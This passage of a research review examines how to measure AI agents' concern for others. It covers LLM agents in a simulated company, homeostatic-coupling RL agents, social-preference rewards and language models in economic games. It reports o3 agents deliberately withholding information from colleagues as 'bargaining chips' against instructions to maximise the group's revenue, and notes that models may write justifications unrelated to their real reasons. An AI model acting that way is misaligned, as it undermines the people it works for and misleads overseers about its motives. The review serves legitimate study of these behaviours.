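while the total it was told to maximise is R₁ + R₂ + … + R₁₀. Sending a piece adds nothing directly to the sender's revenue, but it can add to the total. In terms of the earlier rule, w·b + v > c, the cost c is zero here, so any positive w should be enough, even if v, the expected return, is zero too.

To cooperate perfectly in this company, each agent only has to ask for everything it needs, answer every request truthfully and submit each task as soon as it can. A task takes two rounds, one to ask and one to submit, so ten agents with two tasks each at a time should finish about 200 tasks in 20 rounds. When Yadav and colleagues programmed this routine, the agents averaged slightly more, 204, because the pieces spread and agents sometimes already had what a new task required.

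They then ran each language model under three conditions. In the baseline, the model made every decision. In the second, software requested every missing piece for the agents, which left the model to decide whether to send what others asked for. In the third, software answered every request truthfully, which left the model to ask for the right pieces and submit its tasks. The table gives tasks completed as a percentage of the 204.

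| Model | Model makes every decision | Software makes the requests (tests willingness) | Software answers the requests (tests competence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
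| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both did poorly at baseline, but for different reasons, which the baseline scores alone don't show. o3 did nearly perfectly once it no longer had to decide whether to share, and it gained nothing from having its requests made for it. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but was bad at getting what it needed. GPT-4.1-mini struggled in every condition.

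The baseline scores also barely correlated with the models' general ability, as rated by users of a public comparison site (r = 0.16). With only eight models, a fairly strong relationship in either direction is still possible. The models all date from 2025 and nobody appears to have published a rerun with newer ones, so the percentages are weak evidence about the systems now in use. o3 also did poorly in a larger group, reaching only about 18 per cent of the new ceiling when Yadav and colleagues doubled the number of agents to 20.

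### Why did o3-mini get worse?

o3-mini fell from 50.4 per cent of the ceiling to 17.2 when requests were automated, which shouldn't have happened if automation only removed a burden. When its agents wrote their own requests, they were willing to share enough to complete about 103 tasks, so a lack of willingness can't be the whole explanation for their completing about 35 with automatic requests.

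The share of requests that o3-mini answered truthfully fell from 94.6 to 76.5 per cent, though the size of this drop is uncertain because a separate comparison of episode lengths puts the baseline figure at 70.5 per cent. Small failures add up because each task needs four pieces. If each piece arrived independently with a probability of 0.946, all four would arrive about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent at a probability of 0.765. This is only an illustration, since agents could ask again in later rounds.

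The agents also became worse at finishing their own work. At baseline, they submitted 95.4 per cent of the tasks for which they had every piece, compared with 60.7 per cent with automatic requests. Holding back a finished task costs the agent 10,000 dollars and doesn't deprive a colleague of information, so some of the decline looks like confusion. In every round, the software requested each missing piece from everyone who held it, and o3-mini may have been confused by so many messages. It may also have kept worse track of what it was waiting for when it hadn't written the requests itself.

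In the condition behind the willingness column, every model still had to submit its own tasks and handle a fuller inbox. A high figure in that column shows that the agents shared, but a low one could mean that they refused, overlooked requests, or had the pieces and failed to use them. A cleaner test would have software submit finished tasks as well, and would compare the same number of requests arriving all at once and a few at a time.

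### What the agents wrote about sharing

Each agent had to add a note of "private thoughts" about its strategy to every turn. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these notes for phrases about withholding information, using it as leverage or putting one's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39.3 per cent of o3's notes and 8.1 per cent of GPT-5-mini's, but in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Trading and negotiation words appeared about 27 times per thousand words in o3's notes and about once per thousand in Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

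For o3-mini, the figure was 0.1 per cent. The runs that its notes came from averaged 27 completed tasks, compared with its baseline of 103, so o3-mini did very badly while writing almost nothing about holding information back. This makes deliberate refusal an unlikely explanation for its low score with automatic requests.

Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 withheld information deliberately, and the notes support this. The notes are weaker evidence that o3 understood it would keep its copy of any information it sent. One of its agents planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", although it would have kept its copy anyway. The sample instructions in the paper describe an action to "transfer" information and do not state that the sender keeps it. An attentive agent could have worked this out from its inventory. But if an agent believed it was giving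 away its only copy, it would have thought that helping meant losing information, and its refusal would not show that its w was zero or below.

The count has weaknesses. One search term was "leverage", which can also appear in a harmless plan to use some data. The agents could reread their earlier notes, so a single remark about bargaining might have led to many more. The researchers also acknowledge that a model may write a justification for a choice it made for other reasons.

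Withholding was also a poor strategy for a selfish agent. The o3 agents completed about 34 tasks between them and earned an average of 34,000 dollars each. Under perfect cooperation, they would have earned 204,000 each. Agents that cared only about their own revenue but foresaw this would have had good reason to establish a habit of sharing. Bargaining over something that everyone could have for free may therefore be an error of judgement, so what the experiment classes as a failure of willingness could equally be a failure of competence.

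### Instructions, bonuses and hidden revenues

Yadav and colleagues tried three changes to the baseline. One added an explicit procedure to the instructions, telling agents to request everything they needed, send information to whoever asked for it, and submit tasks as soon as they could. Another paid the sender 1,000 dollars for each piece of information it shared. The last hid the other agents' revenues, public notices, and the agent's own earlier notes. The table gives the change in completed tasks for the six models that had the most room to improve.

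| Model | Explicit procedure | Bonus for sharing | Hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +83% | +191% | +22% |
| GPT-5-mini | +99% | +75% | +49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +78% | +47% | +26% |
| o3-mini | +25% | +20% | +29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +21% | +10% | +4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +64% | +20% | +114% |

The researchers interpret their results to mean that explicit procedures help models that lack competence, while bonuses help those that lack willingness. GPT-5-mini does not fit this neatly. The procedure helped it more than the bonus did, even though it reached 95 per cent of the ceiling when only its competence mattered and so had little need of instruction in asking and submitting. The procedure also includes a direct order to share, which may have helped because GPT-5-mini had trouble getting from the general goal of maximising revenue to the particular act of answering a colleague.

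Hiding information may have helped by removing a ranking that led agents to compete. The agents also lost their earlier notes, so it may instead have helped by breaking a cycle of suspicion. GPT-4.1-mini completed only 25 tasks even after its large relative gain.

The bonus had its greatest effect on o3, which went from 34 tasks to 100. A full task is worth 10,000 dollars and needs four pieces, so one piece is worth 2,500 to the recipient on average. Leaving aside any later return, an agent with weight w should share when

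2,500w + 1,000 > 0,

which is true for any w above −0.4. If the o3 agents had strongly wanted the others to do badly, a bonus of this size should not have persuaded them. Their response is easier to reconcile with indifference, or with a mild reluctance that a small payment could overcome. It also shows that they were able to share more than they had.

An agent that shares for a bonus of 1,000 dollars may be doing so only for the money, so its sharing doesn't show that the bonus made it care about its colleagues. A tester could check by withdrawing the bonus halfway through the test. If the bonus were the agent's only reason to share, it should stop when the payments stop.

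Even the effect on sharing is less clear than the total suggests. With the bonus, o3 agents answered 68.6 per cent of requests, up from 60.1 per cent. The share of ready tasks they submitted rose much more, from 44.6 to 77.4 per cent, even though the bonus paid nothing for submitting. Perhaps the bonus shifted the agents from negotiating towards getting the work done. Agents also learn from the announcement of a bonus that the company wants them to share, which is useful information whether or not they want the money. To separate the effect of this information from that of the payment, a tester could tell some agents that sharing is valued without paying them for it.

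### Concern or obedience?

All of these agents had instructions to work for the group. Gemini 2.5 Pro was following those instructions when it shared nearly everything, and a role-following agent with no concern for the others would have done the same. Its developers had also trained it to answer requests, so it may have just kept doing so in the company. Yadav and colleagues describe the experiment as a test of whether agents carry out a cooperative instruction when their own payoffs neither reward nor penalize cooperation. A high score on that test is encouraging for anyone deploying such agents under similar instructions, but it leaves w unknown.

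Refusal would be more informative if misunderstanding could be ruled out. An agent that valued its colleagues' revenue at all, and knew that sharing was free, would need another reason to withhold, such as the hope of a favourable trade. The agents met again in every round, so v was not zero, and they might have expected to gain more by holding out than by giving freely.

Using ten copies of one model makes this worse. If one agent starts to demand something in return, the others may do the same, and the final score then reflects the dispute between agents as much as any single agent's inclination to help. Melting Pot's method of supplying the co-players would help. A tester could place one language-model agent among nine simple programs that always share, whatever the agent does. The agent would gain nothing by sharing or bargaining, so v would be zero.

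The tester could then vary the instructions, giving some agents no goal for the group and telling others to maximise only their own revenue. An agent that shared under the original instructions but stopped under the new ones would have been following orders. If it kept sharing, a small charge for doing so would help distinguish concern from a habit of answering requests. If sharing a piece cost 500 dollars and the piece was worth 2,500 to the recipient, an agent acting on concern alone should pay only if its w is above 0.2. It should also stop paying when the recipient has no use for the piece, whereas an agent answering requests out of habit would keep paying.

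## Agents built with a known concern for others

Charging agents in the simulated company to share information would give a tester an estimate of their w, but the tester couldn't check it because nobody knows an agent's true w. Medical researchers check a new blood test by trying it on patients whose diagnosis is already certain. A test of prosociality needs similar known cases, which are agents that designers built with or without concern for others. Detecting concern in an agent built without it is a false positive, and missing concern in an agent built with it is a false negative.

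Designers can build concern for others into the rule an agent uses to choose its actions, or into the reward from which it learns that rule. The second method is less certain, because an agent whose reward counts its partner's payoff at half the value of its own may learn to pursue something else, just as the CoinRun agent learned to go right rather than to get the coin. A tester who relies on the reward still has to check what the agent does.

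### Coupling an agent's energy to its partner's

Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, trained agents to keep an internal energy level near a set point, roughly as an animal does by eating. The further the level is from the set point, the higher a quantity called the drive, D. The reward at each step is proportional to the fall in the drive:

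reward = β × (D before the step − D after it),

where β is a positive constant.

The first task imitates experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. At each step, an agent called the Possessor either eats food or passes it to the Partner, which can do nothing for itself. Each agent's energy is High or Low. A High agent that gets no food at a given step has a 10 per cent chance of falling to Low, and a Low agent stays Low until it gets food. The episode ends if either agent is Low for ten steps in a row.

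Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the Possessor. The first had no access to the Partner's energy and regulated only its own. The second could also observe the Partner's energy. The third could not observe it, but its drive included the Partner's:

D = D_possessor + 0.5 × D_partner.

The fourth had both the observation and the coupling. The factor of 0.5 corresponds to w. In this task, being Low adds about 2.9 to an agent's drive. When the Possessor is High and the Partner is Low, passing food removes 2.9 from the Partner's drive but carries a 10 per cent risk of adding 2.9 to the Possessor's. A Possessor looking one step ahead should pass the food if w is above 0.1. If w is zero, it should always eat.

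Over 20 training runs per version, only the two coupled versions learned to keep both agents going for long. The Possessor that merely observed its Partner's need did no better than the one that knew nothing about it. This follows closely from the reward, which gave the Possessor no incentive to use what it observed. An agent that expected a favour in return, or was instructed to help, might use the same observation differently.

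In practice, ending the episode when the Partner fails gave a selfish Possessor very little reason to keep the Partner alive. The reward is for reducing the drive, so a Possessor that is already High gains nothing from a longer episode.

Comparing the observing version with the version that has both features is a useful way to check a test, because both see the same need but only one has a reason to relieve it. The version with coupling alone is a harder case. It passed food often, whether or not the Partner was Low, while the version with both features gave more selectively. Under a control that removes the Partner's need, the agent with coupling alone would therefore count as habitual. This is arguably correct, because although concern for the Partner shaped its policy during training, the trained network receives only the Possessor's own energy level. It can at most keep track of when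 it last passed food, and cannot respond to how the Partner is doing.

Yoshida and Man found the same division between coupled and uncoupled versions in two tasks with movement. In one, the Possessor had to carry food along a row of five positions to a trapped Partner. In the other, both agents roamed an open field, and an agent immobilised by an accident needed the other to bring it food. A selfish agent on the field had only a weak incentive to learn to look after a future rescuer. Accidents struck each agent about once in 2,000 steps, and with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its full value.

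In these experiments, the simulation gave the Possessor its Partner's true energy level. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, also tried a version in which the Possessor had to infer that level from the Partner's "expression", five numbers that a fixed network computed from the Partner's energy level. The Possessor learned to decode expressions by practising on its own, since it knew its own energy level, and then applied the decoder to its Partner's. This worked only because the same network produced both agents' expressions.

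In the five-position task, the pair survived for an average of 2,147 steps when the Possessor had coupling alone, and for more than 2,600 when it also observed the Partner. With observation alone, the pair lasted about 350 steps. A Partner that started at its set point and never received food would last about 333, so a Possessor that only observed evidently gave it almost nothing.

A decoder with random, untrained settings also prolonged survival, to an average of 1,628 steps with coupling alone and between 1,100 and 1,200 with both features. These averages are uncertain by about 800 steps either way. Yoshida and Man did not expect this result and suggest that it may be related to the continuous energy levels in this task, since it did not occur in the simpler one. A random decoder distorts the Partner's signal, but the distorted signal may still rise and fall with the Partner's energy. To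 test whether help depends on information about the partner, a tester has to break that connection completely.

### Switching the coupling off

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, did this in a much smaller agent. Sanyal, an independent engineer, specified the agent's controller by hand, so no training separates the intended concern from the concern the agent acts on. An agent's distress, d, is the amount by which its energy falls short of a set point, and the actor responds to

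d_coupled = d_self + λ·d_other,

where λ is the strength of the coupling. The actor simulates possible sequences of actions and chooses the one that leads to the best internal state for itself, judged by variables that depend on the coupled distress. The score has no separate term for the partner's welfare.

In the first task, the actor chooses once between eating food, passing it to its partner and doing nothing. The actor starts with an energy of 0.55 and its partner with 0.20. An exact calculation shows that the actor switches from eating to passing at a λ of about 0.91. Compared with eating, passing leaves the actor's energy 0.25 lower and its partner's 0.25 higher. An agent that valued its own energy plus λ times its partner's would therefore switch at a λ of 1, so the calculated threshold is close to what the simple model with w predicts.

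The second task requires a plan. The actor starts in the middle of a corridor with food at the left end, its partner at the right end and a hazard between them. Without coupling, it fetches the food, eats it and then does nothing while its partner's energy declines. With coupling, it carries the food the length of the corridor and hands it over at step 9. The table gives both agents' final energies.

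| Task | Coupling | Actor's final energy | Partner's final energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single choice | None | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Single choice | λ = 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Corridor | None | 0.745 | 0.02 |
| Corridor | Coupled | 0.605 | 0.27 |

Sanyal then tested three lesions, which are changes that disable part of a system to see what depends on it. A sham lesion left the coupling working, and the actor still helped. The second switched the coupling off, and the actor stopped helping in both tasks. The third, the shuffled-partner lesion, left the coupling on but gave it an incorrect value for the partner's energy. The actor again stopped helping, although its planner and available actions were unchanged.

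The shuffled-partner lesion is the most informative of the three because its result indicates that the actor was responding to its partner's state. If any additional distress had been enough to make the actor hand over food, a wrong signal might have worked as well as the right one. But the tasks involve no chance, so the 64 repetitions gave identical outcomes and amount to a single case for each condition. The lesions were also easy to make because Sanyal knew where the coupling was. In a learned network, a tester first has to find the part that carries information about the partner.

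Like Yoshida and Man, Sanyal included an actor that had access to its partner's state but no coupling (λ = 0). This actor never helped its partner. Sanyal points out that when λ is zero, the design prevents information about the partner from affecting the actor's actions, so the experiment can't show that observation without coupling is insufficient in other kinds of agent.

The corridor also produced clear false negatives. The actor helped at every λ tested from 0.25 to 1 when the agents used little energy, but at none of them when energy use was medium or high, even though the coupling was built in and working. A tester who looked only at how often it helped in those conditions would have found no concern. The thresholds also differ between tasks, so an actor with a λ of 0.5 would eat the food in the single-choice task but deliver it in the low-energy corridor. To estimate w, a tester therefore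 has to know how much each action takes from the agent, by the agent's own measure, and include some tasks where helping is feasible and takes little.

### Social preferences written into the reward

Other researchers have written concern into the reward for more complex games, using several formulas. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) used social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how people prefer to divide rewards between themselves and others. They express a division as an angle:

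θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward).

An agent that takes everything has an angle of 0°, equal shares give 45°, and an agent that leaves everything to the others has an angle of 90°. Each agent has a target angle and learns to maximise

own reward − k × |target angle − θ|,

where k sets the strength of the preference. If an agent earns 20 while the others average 10, θ is about 27°, and it would be the same if they earned 2 and 1. An agent with a target of 45° therefore wants equal shares but isn't directly concerned with how large they are. If it earns less than the others, it can also get closer to its target by reducing their rewards. This is different from having a constant positive w.

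McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents in Cleanup, a five-player version of the river game, and in a harvesting game where an apple patch dies if someone takes its last apple. In Cleanup, populations in which every agent had a target of 0° earned an average total of −9.9 (totals could be negative because agents could fine each other). Populations with a target of 45° earned 1.1, and those with a target of 90° earned 563.8. A tester who saw only the group's score could therefore hardly have detected the 45° agents' preference for equal shares.

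Individual behaviour can also mislead. In the populations where every agent had a target of 90°, most agents did the work that benefited the group, while a few collected most of the apples. Those few would have looked selfish if judged by their own behaviour, but they had the same built-in preference as the rest. The population had settled on a division of labour in which some agents had to receive the apples.

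McKee and colleagues then examined one high-scoring population in each game, with targets averaging 75°. Agents with higher targets cleaned more pollution and were more likely to spare the last apple in a patch. They also acted somewhat more selfishly than their targets implied, so estimating the targets from how rewards were actually divided would have given values that were too low. These measurements all came from the games and partners the agents had trained with, so they are not evidence of a general tendency to help.

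Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave agents a dislike of unequal rewards instead. With two players, the agent's utility is

U = r_own − α × max(r_other − r_own, 0) − β × max(r_own − r_other, 0).

The α term is a simple model of envy, since it penalises the agent for having less than the other. The β term is a simple model of guilt, since it penalises the agent for having more. With more players, the penalties are averaged over all the others. Because players in a video game rarely earn rewards at the same moment, Hughes and colleagues compared running totals, e, in which older rewards gradually fade:

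e at this step = κ × e at the previous step + the reward at this step,

where κ is a number below 1.

The first formula gives an agent one w when it is ahead and another when it is behind. When the agent is ahead, its utility becomes (1 − β)r_own + βr_other, so w is β/(1 − β). When it is behind, w is −α/(1 + α). Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with an α of 5 and a β of 0.05. With two players, these values make w about 0.05 when the agent is ahead and −0.83 when it is behind. A tester who tried such an agent only when it was ahead would therefore miss its hostility when behind.

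In Cleanup, groups of five guilt-prone agents did well because two of them regularly cleaned. Envy was more effective in the harvesting game, where one envious agent among five was enough to stop the others from destroying the apple supply, by fining those that took too many. The group harvested sustainably because one member was averse to falling behind the others, so treating the group's success as a measure of goodwill would have produced a false positive. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt signal in Cleanup, its benefit disappeared, although the agents were just as averse to inequality. The signal seems to have worked partly by helping the agents connect their actions with distant consequences.

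A third approach makes the agent's concern an input to its network. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, drew new preferences at random for every training episode. Agent i's reward was

Tᵢ₁r₁ + Tᵢ₂r₂ + … + Tᵢₙrₙ,

where r₁ to rₙ are the players' rewards in the original game and the weights Tᵢ₁ to Tᵢₙ add up to 1. With two players, the first agent's w is T₁₂/T₁₁. Each agent received a blurred reading of the weights, together with a measure of how blurred it was, and often had to judge from the other players' behaviour whether they were friends.

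After training, Baker set every agent's weight on the others to zero and told the agents these exact weights. The agents then played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Agents trained without randomised preferences defected throughout. Agents trained with randomised preferences, and with enough uncertainty about them, learned to cooperate with copies of themselves. They also defected more against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated.

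These cooperating agents had a w of zero under the reward in force at the time, so treating their cooperation as evidence of concern would have produced a false positive. They may have cooperated because returning favours earns an agent more reward in a repeated game, or out of a habit learned in episodes with shared rewards.

In another test, an agent watched two others play and then met one of them for the first time in the final round. It was more likely to defect if that player had been defecting against the third agent. The agents could not know which round would be the last, so they could still expect a later return for cooperating in the final round.

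Baker's agents could still be useful for calibrating a test. The tester could raise the stated weight on the partner from 0 to 0.5 while leaving the network and the situation unchanged. In a one-off choice where the partner cannot reciprocate, a good measure of w should rise with the stated weight.

### Concern or relief?

One could say that Sanyal's coupled actor feeds its partner only to relieve its own distress, the alternative to altruism that Batson tested by letting observers leave. Sanyal doesn't claim that the actor is empathic or altruistic. As with Lincoln and the piglets, the distress being the actor's own doesn't settle whether its motive is selfish. We need to know whether anything other than the partner's recovery would relieve that distress.

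In the experiments with direct coupling, the simulation supplied the partner's true energy level, so the agent could reduce the partner's share of the distress only by changing that level. Concern for the partner and a desire for relief therefore always lead to the same action, much as selfishness and devotion did at the gate.

A tester could find out whether an agent responds to its partner's distress signal or to the partner's condition by adding a shutter that blocks the signal. Suppose giving the partner food uses 0.25 units of the agent's energy and closing the shutter uses 0.05. An agent that judges plans by the distress signal it expects to receive should close the shutter and eat the food. An agent that judges plans by the partner's expected condition should leave the shutter alone or keep feeding the partner behind it, because closing the shutter doesn't make the partner less hungry.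 Sanyal's actor judges plans by its own predicted internal state, so it would probably close the shutter if it could predict that doing so would set the partner's distress signal to zero. Nobody appears to have run this experiment.

A similar test could use outward signs of the partner's condition. The tester could offer the agent an easy way to make its partner look well fed, such as a mask that always shows the expression of a partner with full energy. A concerned agent should still provide food, even if that takes more effort, once it has learned that the mask hides hunger. Before then, it might choose the mask out of concern because it mistakes the expression for the partner's real condition.

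These tests suit agents that plan ahead better than agents that repeat what training rewarded. Yoshida and Man's finished policies no longer learn from the drive, and the version with coupling alone doesn't receive the Partner's energy as an input, so it has no signal of the Partner's distress to escape from when it chooses. If a shutter first appeared during the test, such an agent might ignore it because it had no reason to close one during training. The tester would have to let it learn beforehand what the shutter does, without letting it learn that closing the shutter is a substitute for helping.

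### Has anyone validated a helping test?

None of these studies measured a helping test's false positive and false negative rates on a separate set of agents with known preferences, and no such validation appears to have been published elsewhere. Some partial checks exist, and Melting Pot's main score fails one of them because the prosocial populations that Leibo and colleagues trained scored lower overall than the selfish ones.

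Hughes and colleagues came closest with three small games in which two agents collect apples in separate rooms and one of them can press a button. In Dictate, the button sends that agent's remaining apples to the other room. In Give, it adds apples to the other room, and the agent pressing it loses nothing. In Take, it removes the other agent's remaining apples, and the agent pressing it gains none. Selfish agents did not press the button in any game. Guilt-prone agents pressed it significantly more often in Dictate and Give, and envious agents pressed it in Take.

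The games therefore gave the right result for three kinds of agent, including a hostile one. But the agents appear to have learned in the same games used to test them, so the result shows that they could learn what their rewards favoured. It does not show that the games would reveal a concern acquired elsewhere. Guilt-prone agents may also have pressed the button to even out the rewards. A tester could check this by making the other agent richer from the start. An agent that gives only because it dislikes being ahead should then stop, while one with a constant positive w should continue if the benefit is large enough.

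In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) tested people's impressions of agents more systematically. They trained agents in the coin-collecting game with a target angle of either 0° or 45°, and made some of them clumsy by replacing half of their chosen actions. Across three studies, 501 people played with the agents and rated them. Participants rated agents with the 45° target as significantly warmer than those with the 0° target, and clumsy agents as significantly less competent than the others.

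People could therefore recognise built-in concern from behaviour, at least when comparing two widely separated settings in the game the agents had trained on. Counting stolen coins would be less reliable, because the agents with the 45° target were clumsier and so worse at avoiding other players' coins. The study did not include agents that behaved well for selfish reasons, which are the ones most likely to fool a human judge.

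A proper validation would need agents that help others without caring about them, as well as plainly selfish ones. These could include agents that help only while they expect a return, agents that help out of habit, and agents that fine others out of envy and happen to benefit the group. The agents with real concern should vary in how much weight they give to others' welfare, and some should be clumsy. The testers should not know which agents are which, and the tasks should be new to all the agents. Each type should come from many independent training runs. Even if a test made no mistakes on 20 unconcerned agents, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

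Error rates matter most if real concern is rare. Suppose team training produces real concern in one agent out of ten, and a test detects 90 per cent of concerned agents but also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. Among 100 agents, the test would correctly flag nine and wrongly flag another nine, so an agent that tested positive would have only a 50 per cent chance of being concerned.

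## Sharing games given to language models, before and after training

Language models can read instructions, so researchers can test them with the games that economists use to study generosity in people. A prompt gives the rules and payoffs, and the model names an amount or picks an option. The model doesn't need to be trained on the game first, whereas many of the agents in the previous section were tested in the same games they learned in. But descriptions of these games are probably in a language model's training data, and several of the games give even a selfish player good reasons to share.

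### Which games remove selfish reasons to give

The experiments on people used the dictator game, where the recipient has no say, and the ultimatum game, where the recipient can reject the offer. In the trust game, an investor sends part of a sum to a trustee, the experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee decides how much to send back. In a public goods game, each of n players keeps some money or puts it into a pool, which the experimenter multiplies by r and divides equally among all players.

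| Decision | Selfish reasons to give |
|---|---|
| Dictator game | None within the game |
| Ultimatum game, first player | Fear of rejection |
| Trust game, investor | Hope of getting back more than it sent |
| Trust game, trustee | None, if the two will not meet again |
| Public goods game | None in the last round; before that, keeping the others contributing |

Even in the dictator game, the amount given does not directly measure w, the weight a player puts on the other's payoff. If a dollar given is worth a dollar to the recipient, the simple model predicts that a player keeps everything when w is below 1 and gives everything away when w is above 1. A player that gives half must be doing something the model leaves out, such as following a rule of fairness or valuing each extra dollar less than the one before. If the experimenter triples the gift, the model predicts that any player with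 w above 1/3 gives everything.

In a public goods game, each unit contributed returns r/n to the contributor and r/n to every other player. In the last round, a player should therefore contribute if

r/n + w(n − 1)r/n > 1.

With three players, this requires a w above about 0.18 when the multiplier is 2.2 and above about 0.57 when it is 1.4.

In an early study, run in December 2022, Johnson and Obradovich tried to give dictator games real stakes (*Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism*, 2023). They had four OpenAI models play for tokens, the units of text that OpenAI charges for, and told each model that the experimenter would buy the tokens it kept in order to use its services. They first tested whether each model would take as many tokens as it could when there was no recipient. The most advanced, text-davinci-003, did so in 92 per cent of trials. The other three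 did so less than a fifth of the time, so one can conclude little from how much they shared.

In the dictator game, text-davinci-003 typically gave another AI model about a third of its tokens, but gave the experimenter or a charity less than a quarter. Johnson and Obradovich compare this to favouring one's own group. The wording of the prompts may also explain the difference, because they offered to use the shared tokens with the other AI model, whereas the experimenter would "keep the monetary value". It is also unclear whether tokens were worth anything to the model. Taking the largest number on offer may just be the most natural continuation of a text about free tokens.

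### Do a model's words predict its choices?

It would be much easier to ask a model how altruistic it is than to test it. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) compared three measures of altruism in 24 models. The models sorted words such as "generous" and "greedy" into self-interest or other-interest, answered a 15-item questionnaire about their own altruism, and made forced choices in 17 scenarios, such as whether to spend a free Saturday relaxing or helping a neighbour move.

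In the word test, every model associated good words with other-interest. On the questionnaire, the models rated their altruism at 77.5 per cent of the scale on average, and they made the altruistic choice 65.6 per cent of the time. Word-test scores correlated only weakly with choices (r = 0.22), and questionnaire scores correlated slightly more strongly (r = 0.36). Neither correlation was statistically significant. With 24 models, the data cannot show whether self-reports predict choices fairly well or not at all.

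Andric emphasises a gap of about 12 points between how altruistic models said they were and how often they chose altruistically, and calls it overconfidence, but the two percentages come from different scales. Agreeing strongly with a statement about helping others does not imply any particular share of generous choices in 17 scenarios, and harder scenarios would have widened the gap. The ranking of models is more informative. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated itself lower than Grok 4 Fast did (81 per cent against 89) but chose altruistically more often (85 per cent of the time against 56).

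The choices are also an indirect measure of giving. To discourage evasive answers, the prompts asked the model to advise a friend, so the model gave up nothing of its own. One scenario asked whether a friend with $100 should keep it all or donate it all, and a model that recommended keeping it may have been trying to help the friend. The choices also depended on the options offered. In a pilot study that included a balanced option, all the models chose it every time.

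### How far models differ

The largest comparison so far covers 25 models from seven developers and 38 games. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had the models play each other, copies of themselves and simple programs with fixed strategies. They performed similarly in games of coordination and strategic reasoning. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, a 48-fold difference. (The ratio is so large partly because the lowest figure is close to zero. At 3 per cent, it would have been 24-fold.)

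The company that made a model explained more of the variation in cooperation than the model's size, reasoning ability or generation did. The four larger Anthropic models all fell between 69.0 and 71.5 per cent. Other companies' models changed greatly from one generation to the next. Google's rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, while OpenAI's fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 per cent for GPT-5 Mini. The larger GPT-5.4 was back up to 48.4 per cent. Newer models have since replaced most of these, and because results changed so much between generations, the old figures are a poor guide to the newer models.

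Overall cooperation rates combine concern with strategy, since cooperating early in a repeated game can bring later rewards. The last round is more useful. In the version Affonso illustrates, the prompt announced ten rounds. Two cooperators earned 3 points each, two defectors earned 1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator took 5 and left the other with nothing. In round ten, a player that expects its partner to cooperate should do the same only if

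3 + 3w > 5,

which requires a w above 2/3. If it expects its partner to defect, cooperating requires a w above 1/4.

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine and never in round ten. An investing agent behaves this way, treating its partner well only while it expects a return. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9 per cent of the time in the last round, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for people in similar experiments. Affonso suggests that models that cooperate in the last round may treat cooperation as an end in itself, but acknowledges that they may not be inclined to reason backwards from the end of the game. They would also make the same choice if they were continuing a habit from the first nine rounds or following a rule about fairness learned in training.

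If the models had a general concern for others, those that cooperated more should also have been more trusting and demanded less when negotiating with other models. They tended to be more trusting, but they did not demand less. A tester who estimated w from the prisoner's dilemma would therefore have predicted the bargaining results badly.

### Giving at the agent's own expense

Li, Jia and Zhao (2025) looked for altruism in a larger group in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*. They placed 225 agents, all running on the same language model, in a simulated city of nine blocks with room for 50 residents each. A resident is most satisfied when its block is half full. If ρ is the fraction of places taken, satisfaction is 2ρ up to one half and 1.5 − ρ above it, so a block slightly over half full is better than one equally far under.

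This rule sets a resident's interests against the city's. Suppose one block has 20 residents, each with a satisfaction of 0.80, and another has 30, each with 0.90. A resident that moves from the first to the second ends up with 0.88, a gain of 0.08. The 19 it leaves behind fall to 0.76 and its 30 new neighbours fall to 0.88, so the others lose 1.36 between them. An agent should stay put if

1.36w > 0.08,

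or w is above about 0.06. Making the reverse move would be a small sacrifice for a much larger benefit to others.

Li and colleagues found two broad types of model. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the DeepSeek models consistently favoured the city as a whole, even at some loss to themselves. By default, o1-mini, o3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B put themselves first, but they became more altruistic when agents could post anonymous messages on a shared board and like each other's posts.

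Agents that made sacrifices lowered their own payoffs in the simulation, unlike in many cooperation games, where giving benefits the giver later. But the instructions told every agent to consider both its own satisfaction and the city's, so an agent that moved for the city's sake may have been following them. The difference between models may also reflect arithmetic ability, because an agent has to work out that moving will slightly hurt dozens of others, and a model that overlooks this will seem selfish whatever its w.

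### When the agents remember more

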